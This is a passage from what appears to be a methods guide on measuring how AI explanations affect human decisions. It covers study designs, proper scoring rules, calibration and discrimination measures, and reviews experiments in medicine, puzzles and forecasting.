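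An experiment by Uri Gneezy, which List describes, shows how much the design can change a rating. People read about a car salesman who lied about a car's condition, and judged how unfair the lie was. The buyer's repairs cost $250 in one version and $1,000 in the other. Among people who read only the $250 version, 36% called the lie very unfair. Among people who read both versions, only 18% said so about the $250 one. The $250 repair probably seemed less serious next to a $1,000 repair.

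Accuracy is easier to compare between groups than self-reported confidence, because researchers score each decision against the truth. If dermatologists in one group classify 74% of lesions correctly and those in another classify 68% correctly, the two percentages are directly comparable. But if mean confidence on a five-point scale is 3.8 in the first group and 3.6 in the second, the first group may be more confident or may just use the scale differently. Asking people for the percentage chance that they are right reduces this ambiguity by giving them a common unit. Reliance avoids it, because researchers can observe directly whether people follow the AI's advice.

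Ratings are easier to compare in a within-subjects design, because each participant rates both conditions and probably applies the same standard. But seeing both conditions also makes it easier for participants to guess which one the researchers hope they will prefer. Neither within-subjects nor between-subjects designs measure trust or confidence cleanly, which is another reason to treat accuracy as the main result.

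### When to use within-subjects and mixed designs

*Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn, 2012) describes experiments in economics and psychology that researchers have run with both between-subjects and within-subjects designs. The two designs gave the same result in some cases but not in others. So researchers can't assume that a cheaper within-subjects study can replace a between-subjects one, and they have to ask whether the differences between the designs matter for their question.

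List names three assumptions that a within-subjects study needs in addition to the usual ones. For a study of explanations, they mean roughly this:

1. Everyone completes every condition.
2. Nothing else that affects decisions, such as fatigue or practice, changes between the conditions.
3. The effect of a condition ends when the condition does.

The first is easy to meet in a single session, and counterbalancing helps with the second. List considers the third usually the hardest to meet. It is especially doubtful for explanations, since a good explanation should teach people something about the AI that they remember.

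If the assumptions hold, a within-subjects study can show which people an effect helps or harms. List illustrates this with six sports-card dealers who quoted prices to male and female buyers. When he used only the first price from each dealer, the dealers quoted women $1.67 more on average. When he used both prices from every dealer, the average difference was $10, and he could see that three of the six had quoted women a higher price. A study of explanations could show that they help most doctors but make a few less accurate. This would require many cases per doctor, because a doctor who gets seven out of ten right with explanations and six without may just have been lucky.

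List recommends a within-subjects design without reservation only if participants don't notice that they are in different conditions. The card dealers didn't notice because they bargained with strangers all day. Participants are much more likely to notice a written explanation that appears for some cases and not for others.

A within-subjects design can still be the more realistic choice. Greenwald argues that the conditions of a study should resemble the situation researchers want to draw conclusions about. If a product explains only some of its advice, or lets users switch explanations on and off, its users will also experience both conditions. Participants in a between-subjects study who see an explanation with every case may get so used to explanations that they stop reading them.

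A within-subjects design may also be the only practical option when participants are scarce. The nurse-scheduling study had 16 hospital staff, and two groups of eight would have been too small to show much. Researchers in this position should randomise the order of the conditions, leave time between them if possible, and report the results from each person's first condition separately. If those results differ greatly from the overall ones, the earlier conditions probably affected the later ones, though with so few participants the difference may also be noise.

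A *mixed* design combines between-subjects and within-subjects comparisons in one study. For example, Vasconcelos and colleagues compared highlighted paths and written directions between participants, so nobody saw both, but varied maze size partly within participants. Half of the people solved easy and medium mazes, and the other half solved only hard ones, which took about as long. This division is sensible because seeing mazes of different sizes is unlikely to mislead participants.

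The fat-content experiment by Buçinca and colleagues also used a mixed design. Everyone in the explanation group saw both kinds of explanation, so they could say at the end which they preferred. However, their decisions with the second kind may reflect what they learned from the first.

### Staged studies

In a staged study, people answer the same case several times and receive more information each time. Cohen and colleagues used this method in the first of their three experiments. Their participants, 27 master's students, answered up to 16 visual puzzles alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with an explanation. The explanation was a written rationale for one block of puzzles and a heatmap for the other.

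The AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% (p < 0.001) without raising confidence. The explanation then raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 (p = 0.010), while accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%. The explanation didn't help participants catch the AI's mistakes, since when the AI was wrong, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing it. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%.

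A staged study needs few people, because it compares each person's answers to the same puzzle. But the explanation always comes last, and nobody in this experiment answered a third time without one. People may become more confident just because they have thought about a puzzle for longer or confirmed their answer twice. Confidence didn't rise between the first two answers, which is some evidence against this. However, the AI often disagreed with participants at that point, and the disagreement may have prevented a rise.

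Researchers could test whether the explanation caused the rise in confidence by randomly assigning half of the participants to answer a third time without new information. If that group's confidence also rose from 3.61 to, say, 3.75, the explanation would account for only 0.06 of the 0.20-point rise. An empty explanation would be a better control, because both groups would have something to read. The melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues also lacks such a control group, since its clinicians always saw explanations in the last phase.

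Staged studies also make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which few products do. Someone who sees the AI's answer straight away has no earlier answer to defend, so she may accept it more readily. When the AI disagreed with participants in the puzzle study, they switched to its answer 81.8% of the time if their confidence in their first answer was lowest, and 35.9% of the time if it was highest.

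The order of the two blocks may also have mattered. Early in the task, participants who started with written rationales got 43.1% of the puzzles right, compared with 20.0% for those who started with heatmaps. With so few people, the gap could be due to chance or a difference in ability, and Cohen and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

### The same team's between-subjects studies

To test explanations, Cohen and colleagues then randomly assigned 100 students to five groups of 20 and had each student solve ten puzzles. One group worked without the AI and got 24.6% right. The other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written rationale, a heatmap or probabilities, and got between 53.5% and 60.5% right. All four did significantly better than the group without the AI, but none differed significantly from another.

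This result matches the staged study's finding that the AI's answer helps with such puzzles and the explanations add little. But the groups differed in more than the explanations. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers for the group with written rationales, while DCNet, an image-processing network trained on this kind of puzzle, supplied the answers for the groups with heatmaps and probabilities. The prediction-only group saw five answers from each model. The researchers also chose the puzzles separately for each condition so that the AI would get exactly six out of ten right.

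Two conditions can differ even when their models are equally accurate, because one model's mistakes may be easier to spot or one set of puzzles may be easier to solve. If Claude's wrong answers were more tempting than DCNet's, for instance, the rationales could have helped people without raising their score above the prediction-only group's. Random assignment made the participants comparable, but not the puzzles or the models. A cleaner study would give each model its own prediction-only group, with the same puzzles and answers as the groups that see its explanations.

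Participants in the puzzle study also answered questions about understanding, clarity and trust, but not about confidence. So the study can't show whether the increase in confidence in the staged study would appear among people who answer each puzzle only once.

The law-school experiment had a better comparison. The 80 participants, again in groups of 20, answered ten logic questions, and ChatGPT-5 supplied the AI's answers for every group. People who also read ChatGPT-5's rationales got 72.5% right, against 48.5% for those who saw only the answers, and they did significantly better than every other group (p < 0.001). People who saw probabilities got 47.0% right, so the probabilities didn't help. In every group except the one with ChatGPT-5's rationales, people would have done better on average by copying all the AI's answers.

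The paper reports identical test statistics for the overall difference in accuracy and the overall difference in how often people corrected the AI's mistakes, probably because one was copied by mistake. The duplication doesn't change the percentages, and a gap of 24 points is large even for groups of 20.

The experiment had no group that worked without the AI, so it can't show whether the AI's answers alone, without a rationale, helped people. It also didn't measure confidence, so it can't show whether people who saw rationales became overconfident. That would be worth knowing, because they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

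It is also unclear which part of the rationales helped. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four options, describing what the option said and how it related to the argument. People may have benefited from the model's reasoning, or from having each option restated in simpler words. To separate these explanations, a study could add a group that sees the AI's answer with a plain paraphrase of every option, as long as the original rationales but without arguing for or against any option.

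## Scoring decisions and forecasts

Researchers need a rule for scoring participants' decisions. The choice of rule matters because an explanation can raise the score under one rule and lower it under another.

### The share of right decisions

The simplest score is the share of correct decisions. It suits tasks where all mistakes are about equally bad, such as exam questions. But it ignores how much harm each kind of mistake does and how sure the person was.

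Suppose that dermatologists judge 100 lesions, of which 20 are melanomas and 80 are harmless moles, and that missing a melanoma is ten times as bad as removing a harmless mole.

| | Melanomas missed | Moles removed | Right decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction-only advice** | 10 | 5 | 85% | 10 × 10 + 5 = 105 |
| **With an explanation** | 6 | 13 | 81% | 6 × 10 + 13 = 73 |

The explanation lowers the share of correct decisions by four points, but it lowers the weighted total of errors by almost a third. The dermatologists miss four fewer melanomas and remove eight more moles, so the explanation is worthwhile if a missed melanoma is more than twice as bad as an unnecessary removal. Researchers should choose the weights before they see the data, or they could pick whichever weights favour their explanation. They should also report the break-even ratio, which is two to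 one here, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

Balanced accuracy, which Chanda and colleagues used in their melanoma study, also weights errors differently. In the example, each missed melanoma lowers it by 2.5 points and each removed mole by about 0.6. A miss counts four times as much because there are four moles for every melanoma, regardless of how much harm a missed melanoma does.

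Participants should know the weights as well, or the score may fault them for missing a goal that nobody gave them.

### Scoring a probability

A manager who thinks a supplier has a 51% chance of delivering on time and one who thinks the chance is 99% may both place the order. To score the difference between them, researchers have to ask each manager for the probability. Forecasting studies, in which people predict future events, normally do this.

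The most common score for such answers is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

B = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *pᵢ* is the probability stated in forecast *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

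The *logarithmic score* uses only the probability that the person gave to what actually happened:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln qᵢ

Here *qᵢ* is *pᵢ* if the event happened and 1 − *pᵢ* if it didn't. Lower scores are again better. The two scores differ most when a person is nearly certain and wrong.

| Stated probability of an event that does not happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
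| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 1.00 | Infinite |

The logarithmic score makes sense where false certainty would be disastrous. But a single participant who types 100% for an event that doesn't happen makes her group's average infinite. Researchers can prevent this by accepting only answers from 1% to 99%. The Brier score is safer for studies with lay people.

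Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that people get the best score on average by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but states *p*. The Brier score she should expect is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, her expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where lower is better. Her report affects only the second term, which is zero only when she reports her real belief. If she believes 70%, her expected score is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

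Many scores that look reasonable are not proper. If researchers used the unsquared distance between the probability and the outcome, the same forecaster could expect a score of 0.42 for honestly saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Lower scores are better, so she would do best by claiming to be certain. The score would therefore encourage the overconfidence that a study of explanations is supposed to detect.

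### Confidence without knowledge

In 1973, Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. Researchers first sort the forecasts by stated probability, putting all the 70% forecasts together, all the 80% forecasts together, and so on. Then:

B = (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)² − (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Here *fₖ* is the probability stated in group *k*, *nₖ* is the number of forecasts in that group, *ōₖ* is the share of its events that happened, and *ō* is the share of all events that happened. The three parts, in order, are:

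- **Calibration:** how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happened. Zero is best.
- **Resolution:** how well the forecasts separate events that are likely to happen from events that are not. The formula subtracts it, so more is better.
- **Uncertainty:** how unpredictable the events are for someone who knows only how often they happen. It is highest when half of them happen, and the forecaster can't change it.

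Suppose events happen 60% of the time. Forecasters say 70% for every event when they have no explanation and 90% when they have one. Their Brier scores are:

Without an explanation: 0.6 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.25

With an explanation: 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.33

Both groups expect every event to happen, so both are right 60% of the time. A study that recorded only yes-or-no answers would find no difference between them. The table splits the scores and adds a third group, whose explanation helped them tell more likely events from less likely ones. This group gives half of the events a 90% chance and the other half a 30% chance, and the events happen at those rates.

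| Forecasts | Right calls | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 60% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Always 90% | 60% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 90% or 30% | 80% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The group that always says 90% is more confident than the group that always says 70% but knows no more, so they differ only in calibration. The third group is as confident as the 90% group about half of the events, but its forecasts have resolution, and its score is much better. Extra confidence can also improve the score. If the events had happened 90% of the time, raising the forecast from 70% to 90% would have improved the score from 0.13 to 0.09.

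Splitting the score into calibration error and resolution requires plenty of data, because chance makes both look larger than they are when only a few forecasts share a stated probability. With ten forecasts per person, researchers should split the score for each condition as a whole rather than for each participant.

### Paying people for accuracy

Researchers often pay participants according to a proper scoring rule so that they earn the most by reporting their true beliefs. This works only if participants realise that honest reports earn the most. Economists have developed a version called the *binarized scoring rule*, in which a better score raises the chance of winning a fixed prize. In theory, even people who dislike risk then do best by telling the truth.

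In practice, many participants do not report their beliefs truthfully. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that participants strayed further from the truth when they had information about the incentives. When participants chose directly among the possible rewards, most did not pick the one that is best in theory. *Belief Elicitation* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports that more than 40% of answers were false when the incentives were transparent, and that only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Participants were most truthful when they did not see the numbers behind the incentives. The same economists reviewed other experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024) and concluded that the most popular ways of paying for stated beliefs discourage honesty.

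The false answers tended towards the middle of the scale, which could hide the harm an explanation does. If the forecasters in the 70%-and-90% example all moved their answers a quarter of the way towards 50%, they would say 65% and 80%, and their scores would be about 0.24 and 0.28. The measured difference would fall from 0.08 to less than 0.04, although the explanation had distorted their beliefs just as much.

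Hullman and colleagues recommend telling participants how researchers will score them, which seems to conflict with hiding the numbers. The advice matters most when participants choose between actions, because the best choice depends on the payoffs. Participants who state a probability need to know only that an honest answer gives them the best chance of a reward. Researchers can tell them this in one sentence and offer the formula to anyone who asks.

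Prizes for the best forecasters cause the opposite problem. If only the top score wins, exaggerating a forecast can improve the chance of winning, because a cautious forecast will rarely come first. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tried to limit this by drawing the winners of three $100 prizes at random from the top forecasters. They also explained their accuracy measure with an example and made participants pass a one-question quiz on it. Drawing lots reduces the temptation to exaggerate but doesn't remove it, since people still have to reach the top group.

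### Running a forecasting study

A forecasting question needs a closing date, a source that will settle it, and an answer that arrives before the study has to end. Schoenegger and colleagues collected forecasts on 21 November 2023 for six quantities that they could look up at the end of December, such as the number of commercial flights operating worldwide on the 31st. By contrast, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a set of test questions, some of which will not resolve until the end of 2050.

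In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment points out that the questions resolved so far on ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems, are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Their results may not carry over to long-range forecasts. For example, an explanation that helps people predict next month's exchange rate might not help them with a five-year investment.

Participants forecasting a future event can still look up what other people expect. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), prediction-market prices had a Brier score of 0.035 on the study's questions, so a participant who copied them would have appeared highly skilled. *The copier line*, a forum post about ForecastBench, makes a similar calculation on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Copying the market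 price scores 70.93, only 4.67 points less than the typical superforecaster, a person with an outstanding forecasting record.

Researchers can avoid this by choosing questions that no public market covers, or they can show everyone the market price and measure whether participants improve on it. If the AI can search the web, it may find the price too, so researchers should either block its web access, as Schoenegger and colleagues did, or save what it retrieves.

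Recruiting more people does not make up for having few questions. A thousand people who forecast the same six events still face only six outcomes, and a single surprise can change everyone's score. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that even 50 rounds of questions give it only marginal statistical power. Real differences in scores can also be small. The paper lists published ForecastBench scores of 0.121 for the general public and 0.096 for superforecasters, a gap of 0.025. An explanation is unlikely to improve forecasts by more than that.

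All groups should answer the same questions, because the uncertainty part of the Brier score depends on the events. In *Human Capital*, each team got 10 questions drawn at random from a pool of 30. This is fair on average, but some teams will have had easier questions, which makes a real difference between groups harder to detect.

If people have to answer different questions, or answer at different times, researchers can compare each forecast with what others thought. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, calculated:

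Difference = Brier score of the crowd − Brier score of the forecaster

The crowd's forecast was the median of the 11 preceding forecasts by other people on the same question. If the crowd's forecast is 60% and a forecaster's is 80% for an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, so she beats the crowd by 0.12. This comparison gives a forecaster no credit for answering an easy question or waiting until the outcome is nearly certain. An experiment should compare both groups with the same crowd. If researchers compared each group with its own members, an explanation that improved the forecasts of everyone who saw it would appear to have no effect.

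### Experiments with explained forecasts

Businesses were using software to forecast sales long before language models, and managers often made the forecasts worse by adjusting them. Some researchers hoped explanations would help. According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), Goodwin and Fildes found in 1999 that explaining the reasoning behind a statistical forecast improved people's adjustments, but only when the past data followed a simple pattern.

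*The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence, 2006) examined which explanations persuade people to accept a forecast. The researchers gave 116 business students graphs of 30 stock prices, each with a forecast for the next period, a 95% interval and an explanation. The students could change the forecast or the interval. The explanations were short or long, and worded confidently ("definitely") or cautiously ("probably").

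The wording and length of the explanations made no significant difference to the forecasts themselves. Students changed between 41% and 45% of them in every group. Students who read long, confident explanations changed the intervals least, by 13.7% of the width on average, compared with about 16% to 17% in the other groups. One class of 47 students also rated how helpful each explanation was.

| Rating of the explanation | Forecasts changed | Average error of final forecasts | Final intervals containing the actual price |
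|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 54.8% | 26.6% | 71.8% |
| No real value | 41.3% | 19.8% | 80.4% |
| Helpful | 26.9% | 16.0% | 84.8% |

Students made better forecasts when they rated the explanation helpful, but this does not show that helpful explanations improve forecasts. Disagreeing with a forecast may have led a student both to change it for the worse and to call its explanation misleading. Some prices also fluctuated much more than others, which could have lowered both the ratings and the accuracy for those prices.

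A more basic problem is that the researchers generated the prices artificially. The explanations attributed price changes to events such as a new government subsidy, but they could not contain real information about what had moved the price. The experiment therefore measured how persuasive the explanations were, and every student received one, so it cannot show what explanations add to a forecast. Gönül and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Lawrence's team that did test the effect of providing explanations. The explanations increased both acceptance of the advice and users' confidence, but neither result shows that the forecasts improved.

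The last column of the table also needs care, because people can always make an interval contain the answer by making it wide enough. A proper score for a 95% interval adds its width to 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, so forecasters lose points for wide intervals as well as for intervals that miss.

### Language models as forecasting assistants

Schoenegger and colleagues tested advice from AI assistants on 991 people recruited online. Two groups could chat with GPT-4-Turbo while they made forecasts. The researchers instructed one group's assistant to follow the habits of superforecasters, and the other's to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened before. A control group had an older, weaker model told not to give forecasts.

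Each answer's score was its distance from the true value divided by the spread in the control group, so that errors in flights and exchange rates could be averaged. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant and 0.64 with the biased one. Both improvements were far too large to be due to chance.

The biased assistant did as well as the good one even though its own forecasts were worse on all six questions, probably because of a question about Bitcoin's "hash rate", a measure of the network's computing power. The true number was enormous, and some participants may have entered the price of a bitcoin instead. People with the biased assistant gave much higher answers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, average errors were 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 with the good assistant and 0.47 with the biased one. The researchers had not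 planned to leave it out, so this result is less certain, but it shows how much one question can affect the results.

The experiment shows that a capable assistant can improve forecasts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because the groups' assistants differed in model strength, in whether they gave a number, and in whether they gave reasons for it. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the conversation itself may have made people think harder. To test this, they would have needed a group that saw only GPT-4-Turbo's numbers.

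Such a group would be even more important today. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a forum post, language models had overtaken the median member of the public on ForecastBench by October 2025. A modern assistant's forecast could therefore improve many people's predictions even if it came with no explanation.

*Human Capital* also scores people's forecasts with and without a language model. It compares 12 three-person teams working alone with 14 teams that had access to one of four models. The comparison has the same limitation, since a model gives teams forecasts, facts and reasons together.

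### Experiments that isolate the explanation

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) measured both how participants adjusted a system's forecasts of product demand and how satisfied they were with the system. Some saw only the forecast, while others also saw the components the system had built it from. Those who saw the components made fewer and smaller harmful adjustments. Another group could also change the components, and made the most damaging adjustments. Yet participants were most satisfied with the system that showed only its forecast, and those who saw the components more often mentioned being confused.

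*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations on 320 people. Half judged whether a person earned more than a given income, and half judged whether a student would pass or fail a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. A quarter saw no explanation, and the rest saw one in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers used only cases where the model had made the same prediction in all three styles, so the groups differed only in the explanation.

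The explanations did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44). People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its predictions (p = 0.03). This may not have helped because, in an exploratory analysis, reliance rose at least as much when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

| Study | Comparison | Isolates the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
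| Gönül and colleagues | Four styles of explanation | No, everyone had one |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Strong assistant with forecasts against weak assistant without | No |
| *Human Capital* | Teams with a language model against teams without | No |
| *Algorithmic Transparency* | Forecast with its components against forecast alone | Yes |
| Marusich and colleagues | Prediction with a written explanation against prediction alone | Yes |

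None of these studies asked people for probabilities with and without a written rationale and compared their Brier scores. Marusich and colleagues came close, but their participants gave yes-or-no answers and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. That experiment would be simple to run. Two groups would forecast the same events with the same AI probabilities, and only one would see the AI's reasons.

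Having people rate rationales instead of waiting for outcomes is risky. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 55,463 forecasts from a tournament in which people had written down their reasons. Other people's ratings of those reasons had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast. The average rating had a correlation of 0.62 with the length of the text, which was almost unrelated to accuracy. The ratings were better at identifying good forecasters over many questions (0.40), but a user who reads one rationale has to judge one forecast.

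### Decision time

Explanations also take time to read, so researchers should record how long each decision takes. An explanation that speeds people up without changing their accuracy is still useful. In *Light-touch forecasting* (2025), a method unrelated to explanations performed about as well as traditional forecasting and took planners 38% less time.

Decision time should be measured from when the case appears to when the person makes a final decision. Marusich and colleagues started timing only once the whole explanation was on the screen. They found that people took much longer to respond after extremely persuasive explanations, but their figures leave out the time people spent reading as the text appeared word by word. At their average delay of about 0.06 seconds per word, this would omit about six seconds for a 100-word explanation.

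People may take longer to decide because they are checking the advice, so a slower decision is not necessarily worse. Researchers can combine time and accuracy by calculating the extra time spent per mistake prevented. If an explanation adds 20 seconds to each case and prevents one mistake in 100 cases, preventing each mistake takes about 33 minutes. That is worth the time if the mistake is a missed melanoma, but probably not if it is a wrongly sorted email.

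## Measuring confidence against accuracy

Once researchers have scored people's decisions, they can check whether an explanation made people overconfident in them. This works only if the researchers ask about confidence in a way that allows comparison with accuracy.

### Three questions that studies often merge

A person's confidence in her own decision, her confidence that the AI's answer is right, and her general trust in the AI can differ, so each needs a separate question.

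| What it measures | Model wording | When to ask | Compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidence in one's own decision** | "What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that your final answer is correct?" | After each decision, before any feedback | The share of the person's decisions that are right |
| **Confidence in the AI's answer** | "What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the AI's answer to this question is correct?" | After each case | The share of the AI's answers that are right |
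| **General trust** | "I would feel comfortable acting on information from this AI." (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Once, at the end | Nothing directly |

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave ten statements to people who had used an AI fact-checker. One is close to the trust statement. Others concern the AI's honesty and its developers' good intentions, which no accuracy score could confirm. Researchers who want a general measure they can score should instead ask, "Out of 100 cases like these, how many would this AI get right?"

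The first two questions have different answers when a person overrules the AI. In a yes-or-no task, a dermatologist who rejects the AI's diagnosis and is 90% sure of her own should give the AI's a 10% chance of being right. If she accepts the AI's diagnosis, her two answers should be the same. Researchers can use these relationships to check whether participants understood the questions.

Confidence in oneself and confidence in the AI affect reliance differently, because people weigh their own judgement against the AI's. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely too little on the AI. Their decisions might improve if they had more confidence in the AI, but would probably get worse if they had more confidence in their own first answers.

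### Why the scale matters

Researchers can compare a stated confidence of 80% directly with the share of decisions that are right, but a rating of 6 out of 7 doesn't correspond to a particular percentage. Converting the rating doesn't help, because there is more than one way to do it. A mean rating of 5.78 becomes 83% if researchers divide it by seven, but 80% if they treat 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%. If people were right 81% of the time, they would be overconfident by the first method and underconfident by the second.

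A seven-point scale can still show whether confidence rose and whether people were surer when right than when wrong, but not whether they were too sure. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), for example, people evaluated claims and said whether they were unsure, somewhat sure or very sure. Their confidence rose after every style of AI advice, including styles that did not improve accuracy. They may have become overconfident, or may have been too unsure at the start. The staged puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, in which only confidence rose, has the same limitation because it used a five-point scale.

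Researchers who ask for confidence as a percentage should explain the scale before the first case, since some people type 50% to mean "I have no idea" whatever the number of options. Guessing gives a 50% chance of being right with two options and a 25% chance with four. With two options, someone who thinks her answer has only a 30% chance of being right should switch to the other one.

### Overconfidence and the calibration curve

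The simplest measure is:

Overconfidence = mean confidence − share of decisions that are right

Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. If people are 80% sure on average and right 70% of the time, they are overconfident by 10 points. A negative result means they are underconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a test. Every group underestimated its score, by an average of 0.53 to 0.93 questions, and the differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

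An average can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a person says 100% for half of her decisions and 60% for the other half, and gets 80% right in both halves. Her overconfidence is zero, but every number she gave was wrong by 20 points. A *calibration curve* reveals this:

1. Sort the decisions by stated confidence, for example into groups of 50–59%, 60–69% and so on.
2. Calculate the mean confidence and the share of right decisions in each group.
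3. Plot confidence along the horizontal axis and the share right along the vertical axis.
4. Compare the points with the diagonal, where the two are equal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) summarises the curve as the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |cₖ − aₖ|

Here *nₖ* is the number of decisions in group *k*, *N* is the total number of decisions, *cₖ* is the group's mean confidence and *aₖ* is the share of its decisions that were correct. In the example, the error is 20 points. The error doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low, so researchers should report it together with overconfidence.

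### Discrimination

*Discrimination*, which psychologists also call metacognitive sensitivity, is whether people are surer of their right decisions than of their wrong ones. Calibration doesn't measure this. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) warns that researchers often confuse discrimination with the general level of confidence. Even a correlation between confidence and accuracy depends on both. A modest person who rates her confidence as "low" on every decision will show no correlation, although she may have a good idea of which ones are wrong.

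A better measure is the area under a curve (AUC), which researchers obtain as follows:

1. Choose a confidence threshold, such as 90%.
2. Calculate what share of the right decisions reached that threshold, and what share of the wrong decisions did.
3. Plot the first share on the vertical axis against the second on the horizontal axis.
4. Repeat this for every threshold, join the points and measure the area underneath.

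The area under the ROC curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which decisions are right, and 1 means that every right decision has higher confidence than every wrong one. Only the order of the ratings matters, so adding ten points to every rating would leave the area unchanged, and the measure also works with a seven-point scale.

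This measure only works for people who make both right and wrong decisions. *Designing Against Deskilling* excluded 64 of the 146 people in the group without AI, and 63 of the 137 who had only the AI, because they got every decision right or every decision wrong. The people who remain may not be typical. Using more cases of medium difficulty would reduce the number of exclusions.

### Two equally overconfident groups

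In an invented example, two groups each make 100 decisions and get 70 right. Both say they are 90% sure of half their decisions and 70% sure of the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right when 90% sure | 35 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Right when 70% sure | 35 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Mean confidence | 80% | 80% |
| Share right | 70% | 70% |
| **Overconfidence** | **10 points** | **10 points** |
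| Expected calibration error | 10 points | 10 points |
| **Discrimination (AUC)** | **0.50** | **0.74** |

An organisation should prefer group B. Suppose it sends each group's 50 less certain decisions to a second reviewer who catches every mistake in them. The reviewer catches 15 of group A's 30 mistakes and 25 of group B's 30, so 15 wrong decisions get through from group A and 5 from group B.

Overconfidence is also easier to correct than poor discrimination. A manager who knows group B's record can correct its confidence by reading "70% sure" as 50%. If she corrects group A in the same way, she reads both "90% sure" and "70% sure" as 70%, and she still can't tell which decisions to check. The Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination, also favours group B (0.19 against 0.23). The organisation therefore has reason to prefer group B if anyone will use the groups' confidence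 to decide what happens next.

### When accuracy changes as well

Measured discrimination tends to be higher when the task is easier. When a task is so hard that people are guessing, they can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because they got the right ones by luck. So if an explanation raises accuracy, the area under the curve may rise too, even if people have become no better at judging their own answers.

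*Meta-d′* is meant to correct for this. In a task with two possible answers, *d′* measures how well a person tells the two apart, such as melanomas from moles, regardless of whether she tends to favour one answer. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce her pattern of confidence ratings if she made ideal use of her evidence in giving them. If her d′ is 2 and her meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.7. Fleming and Lau would say that she loses 30% of the evidence behind her decisions when she rates her confidence.

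The correction is imperfect. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures of discrimination on large datasets and found that none had every desirable property and that many depended strongly on task performance. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ depends less on performance than the difference between them does, according to *Measuring metacognitive performance*, but its test-retest reliability is quite poor at the usual numbers of trials.

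All these measures need a lot of data. When Rahnev made 2% of the confidence ratings slightly less informative, the measures fell by an average of 1.04 standard deviations with 400 decisions per person, and by 0.35 with 50. Studies of explanations often have 10 to 40 cases per person. In such studies, it makes more sense to report the area under the curve alongside accuracy, and to interpret a higher area cautiously if accuracy also rose. Meta-d′ is worth trying when each person makes hundreds of two-option decisions of similar difficulty.

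### How people judge a language model's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination for the second question, how sure people are that the AI is right. They recruited 301 people online. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Some people got multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others got trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini.

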